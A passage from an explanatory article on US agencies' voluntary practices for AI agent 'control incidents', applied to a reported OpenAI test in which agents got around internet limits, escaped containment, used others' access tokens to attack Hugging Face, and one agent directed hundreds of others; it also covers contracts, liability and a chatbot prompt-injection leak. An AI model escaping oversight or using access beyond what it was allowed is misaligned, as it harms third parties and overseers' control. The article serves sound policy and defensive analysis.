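Three US agencies addressed these problems on 16 October 2026, when they published ten practices for incidents that occur while companies train or test AI agents. They were NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The document refers to "super intelligence" because, as ExecutiveGov explains, an executive order told federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The summaries by National Law Review and The Vanguard USA describe the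 practices, which are voluntary:

1. Give agents only the access they need, send their network traffic through a monitored gateway, and expect them to find any gap.
2. Prepare staff with drills, assess the risks before each run, and start only if senior leaders accept them.
3. Watch for unexpected activity at every level, from the model's reasoning to the network.
4. Test the monitoring tools, and make sure agents can't interfere with them.
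5. Keep the evidence, including model weights, logs and actions that the system blocked.
6. Shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones, and cancel any credentials they obtained.
7. Check that the repaired controls work before restarting, for example by replaying the incident.
8. Tell everyone whose systems the agents compromised, even if those systems were only a step towards another target, and share timelines and transcripts with them.
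9. Make any reports to the government that the law requires, and voluntarily share other incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA.
10. Publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate.

OpenAI could have used several of these in July. The sixth would have favoured stopping the test after the alert of 27 June. Under the seventh, OpenAI would have checked its repairs before resuming the tests on 7 July, a day after it brought a rebuilt package server online. That check might still not have contained the agents, because they got out the next day through a different flaw that nobody knew about. Giving them no shared server would have been safer.

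#### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits or human oversight their operator has imposed. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

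The Hugging Face breach fits the definition. OpenAI had told its agents to hack only the targets in their tests, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their tasks. The activity in May and June probably fits too, since agents had already got around OpenAI's limits on internet access. A company that followed the practices would have treated those events as incidents in their own right before any outsider suffered a serious loss.

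The leak from the bank's chatbot does not fit, because the attacker instructed the chatbot, which the agencies treat as an ordinary security incident. The distinction makes sense for engineers, who would repair the two faults differently, but it doesn't matter to the person whose records leaked.

One agent can also direct others. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that sent hundreds of assignments to other agents during the July tests. If an investigator counted that agent as an attacker, the agents that obeyed it would have been "instructed". The agencies presumably meant to include such cases, since their definition covers several agents acting together, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting one could use the wording to argue that it didn't have to.

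#### What the agencies ask of evaluators

Developers should have independent auditors and evaluators assess their controls, monitoring and ability to detect incidents. This goes further than the METR and Redwood investigation, which looked at the agents' behaviour after the event. An auditor who had examined OpenAI's alert procedures in June might have noticed that on-call staff could let a suspicious test continue.

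The practices also apply to evaluators when they run agents, so Irregular, for instance, would need its own monitoring and way to shut down a test. The agencies expect companies to share lessons with the developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers involved. But the agencies don't specify which company should do each task when a lab and an evaluator run a test together, so the two still need to agree on that.

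### What contracts have to add

CoSAI says its scheme doesn't define consequences for a company that neglects its duties, and leaves liability to the law and to contracts. National Law Review advises companies to check the terms on notice, cooperation, confidentiality and indemnity (a promise to cover another company's losses) in their contracts with model developers. In the loan example, the bank has a contract with the lab, and the lab has one with the neocloud.

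Notice can be slow even if every company meets its contractual deadline. Suppose the neocloud has 72 hours to tell the lab about a breach, and the lab then has 72 hours to tell the bank. The bank may not hear about it for six days. The bank could ask for a shorter deadline, or for the neocloud to warn both companies at the same time.

Customers also need evidence from their providers. CoSAI suggests that cloud providers supply a SOC 2 Type II report, a summary of penetration tests and promised response times for incidents, and that model providers supply descriptions of their models and red-teaming results. Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026) proposes a stricter, four-layer scheme that would require audit evidence from companies wherever two layers meet. Labs would have to produce the equivalent of a SOC 2 Type II report for their models.

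Such documents help a customer choose a supplier, but after a breach the bank would need the logs. The neocloud might refuse to share them because they also contain other tenants' data. A contract can address this in advance, for example by allowing an outside investigator to read the logs and report only what concerns the bank.

Limits on liability can matter more than a finding of fault. They can leave the bank with most of the loss even when CoSAI's chart correctly shows who failed. Suppose, using invented figures, that a leak costs the bank $10 million. Its contracts limit damages to $1 million from the application developer and $2 million from the lab. If both were at fault and paid up to those limits, the bank would still lose $7 million. If the neocloud caused the leak, the bank might have no contract with it to claim under. The lab could claim from the neocloud, but perhaps only up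 to another limit.

Insurance could cover some of the difference. National Law Review expects the agencies' definitions to affect contracts, insurers' questionnaires and the documents companies must produce in lawsuits. A policy that covered only "control incidents" would not pay for the bank's prompt injection, and one that covered only attacks on the bank's own systems might not pay if the bank's agent damaged somebody else's. A company that uses agents needs to check for both gaps.

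### Victims with no contract

OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, but its agents also affected companies and people that had no such relationship with it. The agents used access tokens belonging to Hugging Face's users, took over the application on Modal and stored files in an account at a company OpenAI does not name. In its July updates, OpenAI said its agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the attack, and a few more in other tests.

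The known harm to these people was limited. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which lists five customer datasets that the agents accessed. All five were apparently connected with the tests the agents were trying to pass. The agents also read some technical records of search queries.

OpenAI promised to notify the owners of the services involved. The person whose account the agents used might hear about it only if the service told them. The eighth of the October practices is broader and covers everyone whose systems the agents compromised, but it is voluntary, so victims can't enforce it.

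A victim without a contract with OpenAI would normally have to sue for negligence and prove that OpenAI owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused a loss. OpenAI's timeline of alerts would help show a failure to take reasonable care. According to National Law Review, the October practices are likely to become the benchmark for reasonable care, but a court would have more trouble applying them to events in July, three months before they existed. Somebody whose token the agents used for a few days may have lost too little money to justify a lawsuit.

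Criminal law applies whether or not the companies have a contract. Schneier, a security expert, asked in August why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against computer break-ins. He compared the breach to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that also escaped and spread to other people's computers. But Morris released his program deliberately, whereas OpenAI says it tried to contain its agents and didn't intend their actions. Prosecutors usually have to show that a person meant to gain unauthorised access, which is difficult when the agents chose the target themselves.

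A narrower bill in the Senate would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. The requirement would not compensate Hugging Face or its users, and the timing of a report would depend on which event started the 72 hours. OpenAI opened a security incident over its package server on 5 July, so counting from then, the deadline would have been 8 July, three days before its agents entered Hugging Face. If the 72 hours started only when OpenAI linked its agents to an outside victim, on 20 July, the report would have come a week after the attack ended.
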